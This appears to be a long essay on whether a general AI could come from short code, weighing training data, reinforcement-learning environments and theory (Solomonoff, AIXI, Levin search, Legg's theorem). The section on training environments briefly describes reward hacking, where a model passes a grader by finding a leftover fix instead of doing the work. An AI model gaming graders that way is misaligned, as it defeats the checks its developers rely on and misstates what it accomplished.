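Silver and Sutton don't fully specify the reward. They suggest that a neural network could turn a user's request to get fitter into a score based on heart rate, sleep and steps, and then adjust the score if the user is dissatisfied. But the raw measurements don't determine whether someone who sleeps more and walks less is fitter. If people have to decide such questions for each task, they will again be supplying knowledge by hand.

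Silver has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which reportedly raised about a billion dollars to pursue the idea, according to *Era of Experience* (2026). No general agent that learns this way has appeared yet.

### Replies to Sutton's interview

A week or so after the interview, Patel answered Sutton at greater length in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on Sutton*. He argued that imitation and learning from reward are continuous with each other, and that a model of what people say can help a system learn how the world works. Citing the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's comparison of pre-training data to fossil fuels, he argued that a resource can run out without having been a dead end. A harsher essay, *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, accuses Sutton of ruling out abilities because language models lack some supposed essential property, even when people can point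 to models that have those abilities. The criticism applies to Sutton's claim that language models have no goals, but that claim is not needed for his prediction that experience will eventually supply far more data than text.

Karpathy agrees with Sutton that today's leading models are not pure examples of the bitter lesson. People wrote the pre-training text, curated the fine-tuning examples and chose the mixture of reinforcement-learning environments. He writes that nobody has a single clean algorithm that could be released into the world to learn from experience alone, and he doubts the two usual arguments that one is possible. One is that AlphaZero learned from scratch, but Go is a small closed world with fixed rules. The other is that animals learn from experience, but they are not blank at birth. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes, and Karpathy thinks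 it could never do so if it had to start from random muscle movements.

He concludes that evolution gives the zebra a good starting point through its DNA, and that pre-training on text, which he calls "our crappy evolution", does the same for a neural network. If he is right, a short learning algorithm could still produce a general AI, but it would need a large amount of information before learning by trial and error became practical.

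## How much of a model's ability is specified by its data and training environments?

Most of the information that goes into a language model comes from its data. For one open model with 32 billion weights, the training text is about 2.5 million times the size of the code, even on a generous estimate of the code's length. The weights can hold only a small part of that text, but even that part is probably several hundred times larger than the code. Developers can shift a model's math and coding scores by tens of points by changing less than 2% of its training text. Yet nearly all of the text is public writing that people produced for purposes other than training models.

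### A ledger for one open model

Models released with their data, code and recipes as well as their weights are increasingly rare, according to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on one such model. The Allen Institute for AI released another, Olmo 3, in 2025, in versions with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists the amounts that went into each stage of training.

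The larger version first trained on 5.5 trillion tokens of general text. It then trained on denser material, such as worked math problems, in a shorter stage that the institute calls midtraining, and after that on long documents. In post-training, the model learned to imitate example conversations with the reasoning written out, learned to prefer the better of two answers, and practiced on reinforcement-learning tasks.

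| Item | Amount | Rough size in bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | 200,000 lines, assumed | 10 million |
| Reinforcement-learning tasks | 104,869 | 500 million, at an assumed 5,000 bytes each |
| Pairs of better and worse answers | 200,000 | 9 billion |
| Example conversations | 2.25 million | 50 billion |
| Weights | 32 billion | 64 billion |
| Long-document stage | 100 billion tokens, two-thirds from the midtraining data | 450 billion |
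| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens | 450 billion |
| Pre-training text | 5.5 trillion tokens | 25 trillion |

Text sizes are calculated assuming 4.5 bytes per token, because the institute's cleaned web pages came to 36.5 trillion bytes and about 8.1 trillion tokens. Answers and conversations are counted assuming 5,000 tokens each, the average length in two large sets of reasoning examples the institute collected. The code size is a guess at 24 times the length of nanochat. Adding PyTorch would raise it to about 175 million bytes, still under 0.3% of the size of the weights.

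### Why the raw size overstates the data's contribution

Much of the web is copies, and repeated text adds bytes to a training set but almost no information. The institute began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Its first filters left 38.8 billion, removing exact copies left 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies left just under 10 billion. The institute then put some repetition back by using the best web pages up to seven times. Its 137 billion tokens of GitHub code became 409 billion in the final mix, so each appears about three times on average.

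The remaining text is also predictable, so it compresses well. Dolma, an earlier collection from the Allen Institute for AI, takes up 5,334 gigabytes in gzip form for about 3.1 trillion tokens, or 1.7 bytes a token. At that rate, gzip would shrink the Olmo 3 pre-training text from 25 trillion bytes to about 9.5 trillion.

A language model can compress text further than gzip, since a token that the model predicts with probability q takes about −log₂ q bits to record. The Chinchilla loss formula predicts a loss of about 1.9 for a model and a text of this size, or 2.75 bits per token. The whole text would then take about 1.9 trillion bytes, plus 64 billion for the model's weights. This is only a rough figure, because the formula comes from different text and a different tokenizer.

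The weights can't hold even that much. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured the limit by training hundreds of transformers on random data, which have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorizing them. The amount each model memorized rose with the size of the data set, then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, 32 billion weights can hold 115 billion bits, or 14 billion bytes. Spread over 5.5 trillion tokens, that is 0.02 bits per token, less than 1% of the information in the text, so a model of this size has to discard nearly everything specific to a single page.

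Other measurements put the limit lower. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) puts the capacity at about 2 bits per weight for made-up facts that each appeared 1,000 times in training. Most facts on the web appear far less often, so a real model probably keeps less. Storing each weight in one byte did not reduce this capacity, but storing it in half a byte reduced it to 0.7 bits. The second byte of each published weight therefore seems to add little room for facts. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), a similar experiment with random labels gave only 0.78 bits per weight. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarizes the earlier work as a range of 2 to 4 bits.

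Across these figures, the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 could hold between 3 billion and 16 billion bytes. That is 300 to 1,600 times the allowance for the code, far less than the ratio of 2.5 million, but the data are still much the larger term in the inequality for code plus data. Counting bytes treats them all as equally useful, though, and the switch from LSTMs to transformers showed that they aren't. To find out how much ability depends on the data, researchers have to keep the code the same and change what the model reads.

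### Same code, different data

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) set up a shared test in which the training code stays fixed and only the data change. Its method for selecting web pages includes a small classifier that scores each page for quality and keeps the best. Ettinger and colleagues adopted much of this method. When they needed 250 billion tokens from a pool of a trillion, they got better models by repeating the top 5% of pages several times than by using the top quarter once.

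Their clearest experiment concerns midtraining. They continued training on three different mixes of 100 billion tokens, each less than 2% of all the tokens the model had been trained on by the end. One mix replaced math, code and reasoning examples with additional general text and question-answering. Another replaced question-answering and instruction data with additional math, code and reasoning. The scores below are averages over groups of tests.

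| Midtraining mix | Math | Code | Filling gaps in code | Open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No math, code or reasoning | 27.5 | 11.9 | 0.1 | 72.5 |
| Mostly math, code and reasoning | 60.8 | 35.6 | 37.7 | 65.9 |
| Final mix | 57.3 | 31.2 | 31.7 | 73.1 |

Depending on the mix, the model got between about a quarter and well over half of the math points. The mix had much less effect on open-ended questions, probably because pre-training had already covered that material. Every mix was the same size, so adding math meant removing something else. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024), which compares mixtures of code and prose at a fixed total, notes that a developer who wants better coding would simply add more code. A developer with a bigger budget may therefore see smaller losses than those in the table.

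Any further training might have raised the scores, so the Olmo team also ran trials that used less compute and included a control. They continued training one copy of a model on 5 billion tokens of web pages and another on 5 billion tokens of a mix that included new reasoning problems. On GSM8K, a grade-school math test, the copy trained on web pages scored 18.4 and the copy trained on the mix scored 26.8. On HumanEval, which asks for short programs, the scores were 7.9 and 19.5. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the copy trained on the mix did slightly worse, scoring 53.7 against 55.2.

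A comparison between model generations supports the same conclusion. Olmo 3 has nearly the same design as its predecessor, OLMo 2, but was trained on much more science, math and code. Between the two 7-billion-weight versions, the coding average rose from 10.4 to 30.7 and the math average from 41.7 to 54.7, while the score on Jeopardy trivia questions fell from 70.8 to 60.4. Olmo 3 was also trained on about 50% more tokens, which may explain part of the gains but hardly explains the lower trivia score.

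A good mixture of training data can have a very short description. To choose theirs, Ettinger and colleagues trained many tiny models, with 30 million weights each, on different proportions of text, and fitted a formula that predicted the scores from the proportions. The resulting mixture for web pages is specified by 24 numbers, one for each topic. A model with a billion weights scored higher on average when trained on this mixture than on the natural proportions, and did worse on only 13 of 54 tests. Finding those numbers took a lot of compute, as finding short code changes does.

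In data experiments, test questions can leak into the training text, a problem that code experiments mostly avoid. Some of the public data sets the institute considered contained entire tests. When it removed the copies, scores fell substantially on some tests, including DROP and SQuAD, which measure reading comprehension. GSM8K had also leaked completely, but the model did better on it without the copies, apparently because they were in a different format from the test.

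### Does the order of the data matter?

A developer can also keep the text the same and change its order. A curriculum is a deliberately chosen order, usually from easy to hard.

The largest gains from ordering training data come from small data sets. In *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (2025), researchers sorted examples by influence, an estimate of how much training on one example affects the model's performance on others. The best curriculum beat random order by up to 12.42 percentage points for RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, and by up to 4.62 for a Llama-type model, which predicts the next token. The most influential examples were the easier ones, but the researchers suspected that the gains came more from how networks train than from any resemblance to how children learn.

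Curricula often leave out the hardest text, which could help by itself. To separate the effect of selection from that of ordering, *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) took three curricula that had reached their best result early, shuffled the text each had used up to that point, and trained again. The shuffled selection did better than the full data in random order, so selection helped. The same text in curriculum order did better still, so ordering helped too.

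The order of training data seems to matter less as models grow. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compares random order with three curricula based on linguistic difficulty, using models of several sizes from the Pythia family. All the models went through the same sequence of phases. Random order made training less stable in the smaller models, but the difference shrank as size increased. Sorting by difficulty also sorted the text by source, so the experiment can't separate the effects of difficulty and source.

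These curricula add almost nothing to the length of a description, because a rule such as "sort by this score" takes only a few lines of code. Specifying an arbitrary order for the 3.87 billion documents that Olmo 3's pre-training mix draws on would take about 15 billion bytes, as much as the weights can hold by the highest estimates. Nobody has shown that an order without a short rule would improve a model enough to justify that added length.

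The Olmo stages are a coarse curriculum, with general text first and specialized material near the end. Ettinger and colleagues kept question-and-answer and similar task data out of pre-training, partly because the supply was too small and partly because it affects test scores so strongly that it would have hidden the effects of everything else.

### How a training environment specifies a task

Pre-training gives a model text that people wrote, whereas reinforcement learning gives it tasks to attempt and scores the results. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for a newsletter of the research organization Epoch AI, describe an environment as the actions open to the model, such as running code or clicking buttons, and the surroundings that determine their effects, such as a set of files or a copy of a website. A task adds a prompt and a grader, which is usually a program.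 In one common type, the environment is a software project as it stood before someone fixed a bug, the prompt asks for a fix, and the grader runs the project's tests.

The model attempts each task several times, and training strengthens whatever did better than average. Olmo 3 uses the rule

A = r − (mean r of the group),

where r is the reward for one attempt and the group is all the attempts at the same task. If two attempts out of eight succeed and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the mean is 0.25. Each success gets A = 0.75 and each failure −0.25, and the training step makes the tokens of the successful attempts more likely and those of the failures less likely. When every attempt gets the same reward, A is zero for all of them and the model learns nothing, so the Olmo software drops such groups.

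Tasks therefore have to be hard but not impossible. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted the model to succeed on at least 2 or 3% of attempts. At a 2% success rate, a group of 64 attempts has a 73% chance of including at least one success, while a group of eight has a 15% chance. One researcher suggested retiring a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time.

The grader defines what the developer wants without describing how to achieve it. For math, Olmo's grader compares the final answer with a reference answer and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For code, it runs the submitted program on test cases. For instructions such as a limit on length, small functions check each constraint and give a reward only if the answer meets all of them. For ordinary conversation, where no such check exists, another language model scores the answer between 0 and 1.

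Each of these graders also leaves something out. One researcher told Barber and Denain that a project's tests give the same reward to every solution that passes, even though some have better engineering trade-offs. A model can also earn the reward without doing the work, for example by finding the fix in a later version of the project that the environment's builder forgot to remove. This is called reward hacking, and the interviewees consistently named resistance to it as the most important quality of an environment.

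Rewards carry very little information, as Turing noted. A grader that gives 1 or 0 supplies at most one bit per attempt, so ten million graded attempts supply at most 1.25 million bytes. The gains can still be large, presumably because the model already has most of what it needs and the rewards select among things it can do some of the time. Ettinger and colleagues extended their reinforcement learning from 750 steps to 2,300 on the same set of tasks. The score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, rose from 47.6 to 68.1, and the score on a 2025 math competition rose from 72.5 to 78.1. Most other scores barely changed. The additional ability came from more compute, but it was largely the kind that the graders measured.

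### What laboratories pay for environments

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI and chips, counted more than 35 companies selling training environments. It put the price of a replica website at about $20,000 and reported that OpenAI had bought hundreds to train ChatGPT's agent, which would come to several million dollars at that price. A convincing copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost about $300,000, according to one of Barber and Denain's interviewees.

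Most tasks cost $200 to $2,000, and they rarely cost as much as $20,000. Contracts often cost six or seven figures a quarter, and exclusive rights cost four or five times as much as shared ones. Barber and Denain also relay an estimate by Mechanize, a company that makes training environments, that a laboratory spends about $2,400 on compute for each task it trains on, so a badly made task can waste more money on compute than the task itself cost.

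Total spending is less certain. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an analysis by the venture capital firm Wing, estimates that Anthropic was spending tens of millions of dollars a year on environments for coding and computer use, and projects that laboratories' spending will grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Even fivefold growth would leave Anthropic well short of $1 billion. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes figure of about $500 million a year for the six largest Chinese laboratories' spending with American data-labeling companies, but only part of that goes to environments.

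The shift toward reinforcement learning is clearer than the total spending on environments. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, Kantrowitz (2026) reported that reinforcement learning made up more than half of the training work at Scale AI, a large data supplier, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. Still, OpenAI's research compute is projected to cost about $19 billion in 2026, many times any estimate for environments.

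If the discussed billion dollars were all spent on tasks at $200 to $2,000 each, it would buy 500,000 to 5 million of them. Olmo 3 trained on about 105,000 tasks, which would have cost $21 million to $210 million at those prices. The compute for the original 32-billion-weight reasoning model cost about $2.75 million, assuming the institute's price of $2 per chip-hour. The institute avoided the larger bill by collecting most of its tasks from public data sets. Many were math problems with a known answer, which are the cheapest kind to make.

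### Is the data the real program?

These facts support the view that developers now program a model mainly through its data and environments. An article in IEEE Spectrum argued that size alone will bring AI only limited progress, and that the next leap will come from better data and environments built for models to learn in. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* attributes the whole improvement between releases that share a base model, such as Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, to post-training. Outsiders can't check that because the companies don't publish their recipes, and post-training gains also depend on compute and better methods. The Olmo experiments are more persuasive because the scores changed while the code stayed the same.

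The objection to calling this data a program is that hardly anyone wrote it to be one. Web pages make up 76% of Olmo 3's pre-training tokens, scientific and other academic documents about 14%, and GitHub code 7%. Their authors were writing for other people. The Allen Institute for AI labels some 57 billion of the model's midtraining tokens as synthetic, meaning that a program or another model produced or reworked them for training. These tokens are about 1% of all the text used to train the base model. Other language models wrote much of this synthetic text. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3 rewrote web pages about math to make them clearer. For this text, people mainly supplied the prompts and filters and chose the sources.

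The public web pages still count toward a full description of Olmo 3, but a developer doesn't have to write them, so most can be left out of an estimate of the deliberate work a general AI would take. The important unknown is how much this work must grow as a model takes on more kinds of tasks. Chetan Rane, who leads Scale AI's work on agents and environments, told Kantrowitz that "some amount of generalization happens" from one task to another but that there are "fundamental limitations". His company sells environments and gains if laboratories need a lot of them, but one environment builder also told Barber and Denain that math tasks transfer to other abilities less well than other kinds of tasks do. If every profession needs its own environments, most of the work in building a general AI will lie outside the learning code.

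One ability in the Olmo experiments appeared only with targeted training. In the fill-in-the-middle test, a model sees the beginning and end of a piece of code and has to write the missing part. Olmo 3's pre-training text includes about 400 billion tokens of ordinary code, yet the model that then trained on a mix without code scored 0.1. The model that trained on the final mix, which includes 10 billion tokens of code prepared for this task, scored 31.7. The training software was the same for both, as we would expect if the data acts as the program.

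But the institute used a program to make the examples of filled gaps, rather than paying people to write them. The program cut half of a set of public GitHub files into a beginning, a middle and an end, so that the model had to predict the middle from the other two parts. A simple version of that program needs only a few dozen lines, and we could count it as code just as easily as data. Part of the jump may also come from learning the format of the question. In a separate trial, unfamiliar formatting markers alone cut the GSM8K score from 49 to zero, because the model kept printing the markers and the grader couldn't read its answers.

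Public code already contained everything this ability required except the arrangement. Skill at making slide presentations is harder to obtain that way, because no simple rule can identify which public slides are clear and attractive. According to ChinaTalk, data companies build a copy of PowerPoint to train this skill, and may hire management consultants and professional designers to write the grader's rubric.

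## Does theory allow a powerful learner to be short?

Theory allows a powerful learner to be short if it can use enough compute. Theorists have defined a predictor and an agent that are ideal in a precise sense, each in a line or two of mathematics, but no computer can run either of them. Among programs that computers can run, a predictor that can learn every sequence up to a given complexity must itself be about that complex. But the sequences behind this result are extremely slow to compute, so it doesn't rule out a short program that can learn real-world sequences. Finding such a program is a separate problem that blind search can't solve.

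### Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, proposed a general way to predict the next item in a sequence. Given a string of bits, the predictor assigns a probability to the next one. It considers every possible program for some fixed general-purpose computer. A program of ℓ bits starts with a weight of 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight. The predictor runs all the programs and discards any whose output doesn't match the bits so far. It then takes the weighted average of the remaining programs' predictions for the next bit.

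Suppose the string so far is 01010101 and only two programs remain. One is 20 bits long and repeats 01 forever. The other is 30 bits long and prints 01010101 followed by ones. The shorter program has 2^10 = 1,024 times the weight of the longer one, so the predictor gives a probability of about 99.9% that the next bit is 0. If the next bit is 1, the shorter program is eliminated and the longer one determines the following prediction. In the full scheme, infinitely many programs always remain.

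For a sequence that some program generates without any randomness, *Monotone Conditional Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* gives the guarantee as

Σ (1 − pₜ) ≤ K ln 2,

where pₜ is the probability that the predictor gave to the true bit at step t, and K is the Kolmogorov complexity of the sequence. To see where the limit comes from, multiply together all the probabilities that the predictor gave to the true bits. The product can't fall below 2^−K, because the shortest correct program never drops out and has that much weight on its own. Whenever the predictor favors the wrong bit, the true bit had a probability of at most one half, so the product at least halves. It can halve at most K times, so the predictor makes at most K wrong guesses. If a 10,000-byte program generates the sequence, the predictor makes at most 80,000 errors, however long the sequence runs.

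Solomonoff's first paper contained few rigorous results, and he published an error bound 14 years later, according to *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*. His bound also covers random sources, as long as a program can compute their probabilities. It limits the total number of errors but not when they occur, and it applies only to prediction, not to choosing actions.

No computer can run this predictor. Computing the exact weights would require determining which programs will eventually print another bit and which will run forever without printing one, and no program can decide that in general. A computer can approach the true weights by running more and more programs for longer and longer, but it can't compute how far off its estimates still are.

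### AIXI

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, extended this predictor to an agent called AIXI. In each cycle the agent takes an action a, then receives an observation o and a reward r. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line:

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q) 2^−ℓ(q).

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each q is a program that could be the agent's environment, and the last sum includes every q that would respond to the actions a₁ to aₘ with the observations and rewards listed. As before, shorter programs count for more. The bracket adds up the rewards from the current cycle, k, to the agent's last cycle, m. The alternating sums and maximums average over the environment's possible responses and choose the best action at each cycle. With two possible actions and two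 possible responses, planning ten cycles ahead involves 4^10, or about a million, branches, and each needs a sum over all programs.

Hutter sees no reason one line could not describe ideal intelligence, since the rule z → z² + c produces endlessly detailed fractals. Schmidhuber had this sort of example in mind when he said that provably optimal problem solvers take only a few lines.

AIXI's guarantees are weaker than those for prediction. Hutter proved that it is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, then proved that every agent has this property, even one that never does anything. For any other agent, some computable environment gives full reward forever to an agent that does nothing at the step where the two first differ, and zero to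 an agent that does anything else. The other agent does worse than the idle one there, so it does not do at least as well in every environment.

Leike and Hutter also showed that AIXI's behavior can depend heavily on the language used to measure program length. For any computable way of behaving, they construct a language that gives a large weight to an environment that looks normal while the agent behaves that way, but permanently stops giving reward once it deviates. AIXI then never deviates unless it expects almost no reward, so it never finds out that deviating would not have ended its reward. In a task that rewards correct predictions, it could keep getting only a third of the bits right, which is worse than guessing.

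A small change of language can cause this. If "almost no reward" means less than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, every ordinary program is only about ten bits longer in the new language. For Solomonoff's predictor, ten extra bits would raise the limit on the number of errors by only ten. Agents are more vulnerable because they learn only about the actions they try. Forcing AIXI to explore removes this dependence on language in the long run, but the agent has to take actions that it expects to be very harmful or dangerous.

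Even with a sensible language, AIXI would start with no knowledge of our world. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, even though AIXI would do better than Google's self-driving system in environments unrelated to driving.

AIXI is also uncomputable. Hutter defined a computable version, AIXItl, that outperforms any other agent whose program has at most l bits and runs for at most t steps, but its computation time is on the order of t × 2^l. A much cruder approximation, MC-AIXI-CTW, uses a data-compression method in place of the set of all programs and samples possible futures at random. It learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. This is evidence that the idea can guide the design of real learners, but the games are small and the approximation drops most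 of what makes AIXI universal.

### Levin search and the factor of 2^64,000

AIXItl's factor of 2^l comes from trying every program of up to l bits. It also appears in universal search, which Leonid Levin published in 1973. Levin has written that the idea came from Kolmogorov's work on complexity.

*Algorithmic Information Theory* introduces universal search with two algorithms for the same problem. If we don't know which is faster, we can run them in alternation and stop when either finds an answer, which takes at most about twice as long as running the faster one alone. Levin search does this with all programs at once, and gives a program of l bits a share 2^−l of the running time. Since most programs produce nonsense, it checks every output. If some program of l bits can find and check a solution in t steps, the search finishes within about

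2^l × t steps.

No program can be faster than the search by more than a constant factor, because the search gives every program a fixed share of the time. But this constant can be enormous. A 200-line file at 40 bytes a line has 8,000 bytes, or 64,000 bits, so finding it by search would take up to 2^64,000 times as long as running it.

| Program to find | Bits | Factor 2^l |
|---|---|---|
| Five characters | 40 | about 10^12 |
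| One 40-byte line | 320 | about 10^96 |
| Zhang's compressed microgpt, if the language includes gzip | 12,000 | about 10^3,612 |
| 200 lines of 40 bytes | 64,000 | about 10^19,266 |

Faster computers hardly help, because a computer a trillion times faster could search programs only five characters longer in the same time. The 1.3 × 10^22 operations in the Chinchilla example would be enough to search programs of only about 73 bits, or nine characters, even if each test took one operation. A program short enough to read in an afternoon can therefore be impossible to find by blind search.

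Levin search also needs a quick way to check answers. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, lists reinforcement learning among the problems that don't meet this requirement. Checking a candidate learning algorithm takes a training run, and there is no agreed test for a general AI.

Hutter's paper describes a different algorithm that needs no such check. It searches for mathematical proofs that a program solves the problem within a stated time, and runs the best program it has found so far. For large enough problems, it takes about five times as long as the fastest program with such a proof. But the initial search can take more than 2^L steps, where L is the length of the proof in bits, so finding a proof of even a few thousand bits is infeasible.

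Changing the weights can make universal search practical. If the search gives the right program a share P of its time, the slowdown is 1/P, as *The New AI* (2003) explains. In *Towards Practical Universal Search*, Schaul and Schmidhuber greatly reduced the slowdown by giving short codes to programs made of a few powerful instructions suited to the problem. With a library of 64 commands, each command takes six bits, so a program of ten commands takes 60 bits and the slowdown falls to about 10^18. But people first have to know which commands to put in the library.

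### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) described a program that could improve itself. Its initial code contains axioms that describe the hardware, the code itself, whatever is known about the environment, and a measure of success. It also contains a searcher that goes through possible proofs. When the searcher proves that a rewrite of the code would raise the measure of success, the program makes the change, which may replace the searcher too. The proof has to show that rewriting now is better than continuing to search for other rewrites, so Schmidhuber calls each rewrite globally optimal.

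The starting program could be quite short, but it can make only the changes that it can prove useful. Developers had no such proofs for the changes that improved language models, such as the switch from LSTMs to transformers. They found that these changes worked by training networks. A machine that required a proof would probably have missed them, unless its axioms included enough about text and neural networks to prove them useful.

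### Legg's theorem

Solomonoff's predictor is short and universal but uncomputable. Shane Legg, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), asked whether a computable predictor could be nearly as general and still be simple. He allowed the predictor unlimited time, memory and data. It reads the bits of a sequence so far and must always stop and output a guess for the next one. It learns the sequence if, from some point on, every guess is right.

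The theorem is that, for every n, if a predictor p can learn all sequences with a Kolmogorov complexity of at most n, then

K(p) > n − c,

where c is a constant that does not depend on n or p. A predictor that can learn everything up to a million bits of complexity must have about a million bits of complexity itself.

The proof builds a sequence that the predictor p always gets wrong. Each bit is the opposite of what p guesses after seeing the earlier bits. For example, if p first guesses 0 and then always guesses that the last bit will repeat, the sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. A program that generates such a sequence needs only a copy of p and a few instructions for reversing its guesses, so the sequence has a complexity of at most K(p) + c. Since p can learn every sequence with a complexity of at most n but can't learn this one, this sequence must have a complexity above n. Therefore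 K(p) + c is greater than n.

Making the predictor give probabilities doesn't avoid the problem, because the sequence can always continue with the bit that p considers less likely.

Legg also proved that the limit is nearly exact by constructing a predictor only slightly longer than n bits. It runs all programs of up to n bits side by side and follows one whose output matches the sequence so far. Some of these programs eventually stop printing. To avoid waiting for them forever, the predictor stores the number of programs that never stop, and moves on when that many have produced the next bit. Storing this number takes about n bits. These bits hold information about which programs keep printing, rather than facts about the world that the predictor could have learned from the sequence.

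### What can't be proved about powerful predictors

Legg's second result limits what can be proved about powerful predictors. It applies to any formal system of mathematics that proves only true statements and can express statements of the form "p can learn all sequences up to complexity n", where p is a predictor. Above some value of n, the system can't prove any such statement, although infinitely many of them are true.

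The argument resembles the earlier proof that K is uncomputable. If the system could prove such a statement for a large n, a short program could go through all proofs in order and print the predictor p named in the first such statement. That program needs only the system's rules and the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write, so p would be far simpler than the first theorem requires.

Legg estimates that the limit would be around n = 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, for reasonable choices of formal system and language. That length is in the bare language of a theoretical machine, not in Python. He concludes that developing very general predictors must eventually become mainly experimental, as developing language models already is.

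### What the theorem implies for learners of the actual world

The theorem rules out a short computable predictor that can learn every sequence up to a high complexity. People can't learn every such sequence, and a general AI doesn't need to, so the theorem gives no minimum length for a general AI.

A simple predictor can also learn sequences far more complex than itself. One that always guesses 0 will learn any sequence of a million random bits followed by zeros. One that looks for repetition can learn an endlessly repeating random million-bit string after seeing the string once or twice. In these cases the complexity comes from the data, as it does when a short training program produces a large language model.

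The sequences that require a complex predictor also take extremely long to compute. Legg proved that one fixed, short predictor eventually learns every sequence whose nth bit takes fewer than 2^n steps to compute. After n bits, it runs each program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps and predicts using the first one whose output matches the bits so far. By the thousandth bit, the limit on computing the sequence is about 10^301 steps, far more than any computer could perform. This is consistent with the first theorem. Some sequence still defeats this predictor, but generating that sequence requires running the predictor, which takes more than 2^n steps for the nth bit. So if a computer could simulate the processes behind the events we want to predict in any reasonable time, theory permits a short program that eventually learns to predict them.

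This predictor is only guaranteed to succeed eventually, which is a serious limitation. After only 100 bits, or about twelve characters of text, it would need up to 2^202 steps, or about 6 × 10^60. Legg's definition of learning also sets no limit on how many errors the predictor can make before it starts predicting everything correctly. A useful learner has to succeed with limited data and compute, and Legg's results don't determine how long such a learner must be. Built-in knowledge could make it longer but much faster.

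Legg notes that his argument also works for measures of complexity that count running time, because a practical predictor is fast and the sequence that defeats it is therefore quick to generate. For example, anyone with a copy of GPT-2 could write a text that it always predicts badly by repeatedly adding the token to which it gives the lowest probability. Nobody needs to predict such gibberish. A more realistic concern is that an opponent in a game could exploit an AI in a similar way, given a copy of its program and enough compute.

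### No free lunch

David Wolpert proved in 1996 that, averaged over all possible problems with two labels, every learner labels 50% of unseen examples correctly. This and the other "no free lunch" theorems of the 1990s seem to count against any general learner, short or long. Suppose a learner sees 1,000 photographs labeled "cat" or "dog" and then has to label ten more. If every labeling of all 1,010 photographs is equally likely, then after the learner has seen the first thousand labels, all 2^10 = 1,024 ways to label the last ten are still equally likely, so any method gets five right on average.

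Some researchers concluded that each kind of problem needs its own specially designed learner. If so, a general AI would need many of them, and its code might be long for the reason Minsky gave.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, reply that the real world is not a random draw from all possible problems, almost all of which have incompressible labels. They prove their own version of the theorem, in which a classifier can do better than chance on random labels only to the extent that its description stores them. With a million random two-way labels, a 10,000-bit classifier can reduce the loss by only about 1% compared with guessing.

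Goldblum and colleagues trained networks on real data sets of photographs and tables, compressed the networks, and counted the bits needed to store the code, the compressed network and the corrections to its errors. For most of the data sets, the total was well below the number of bits needed to list the labels, which would almost never happen if the labels were random.

They also tested whether each kind of data needs its own design. They arranged tables about subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays as if they were images, and gave them to convolutional networks. The tables had no spatial structure, but the networks still learned to predict the labels. The researchers could guarantee much of this performance from the size of the compressed networks alone, using the bound

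error on new examples ≤ error in training + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

where K is the length of the trained network's description in bits, n is the number of examples, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. For a network that compresses to 10,000 bits and has trained on a million examples, the extra error is at most about six percentage points with 95% confidence. The bound depends on the length of the trained model, not on the length of the program that trained it.

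Goldblum and colleagues also argue that a single program can try many learners and keep whichever does best on held-out examples. This loses little accuracy. With 1,000 learners and 10,000 held-out examples, the standard bound on the error in each measured score is about two percentage points. The program could still need a lot of code if the learners have little in common.

Goldblum and colleagues give good evidence against the claim that no general learner can exist, but weaker evidence on how general one short learner can be. Most of their data sets are standard benchmarks, which people collect because they expect to find a pattern. A preference for simple answers is also an assumption about the world, and it depends on the language that defines simplicity. But building this preference into a learner need not take much code. Solomonoff's predictor does it by giving each program of length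 ℓ the weight 2^−ℓ, and Goldblum and colleagues found that language models with random weights already prefer simple sequences.

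## Can automated search find compact learning algorithms?

Automated search has found learning programs a few lines long, and some of them outperform hand-designed ones. In every case, people supplied the building blocks and the scoring method, and usually a working program to start from. Almost everything the searches found was a variant of a known method. The best candidate for something new, a reinforcement-learning rule published in 2025, is a file of learned weights rather than a short, readable program.

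### AutoML-Zero: learning programs from arithmetic

Blind search is impractical for all but the shortest programs, as the running time of Levin search shows. Evolutionary search tries far fewer candidates. It keeps a collection of programs, copies one that scores well, changes the copy at random and repeats. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) used this method at Google to look for entire learning algorithms, starting from empty programs.

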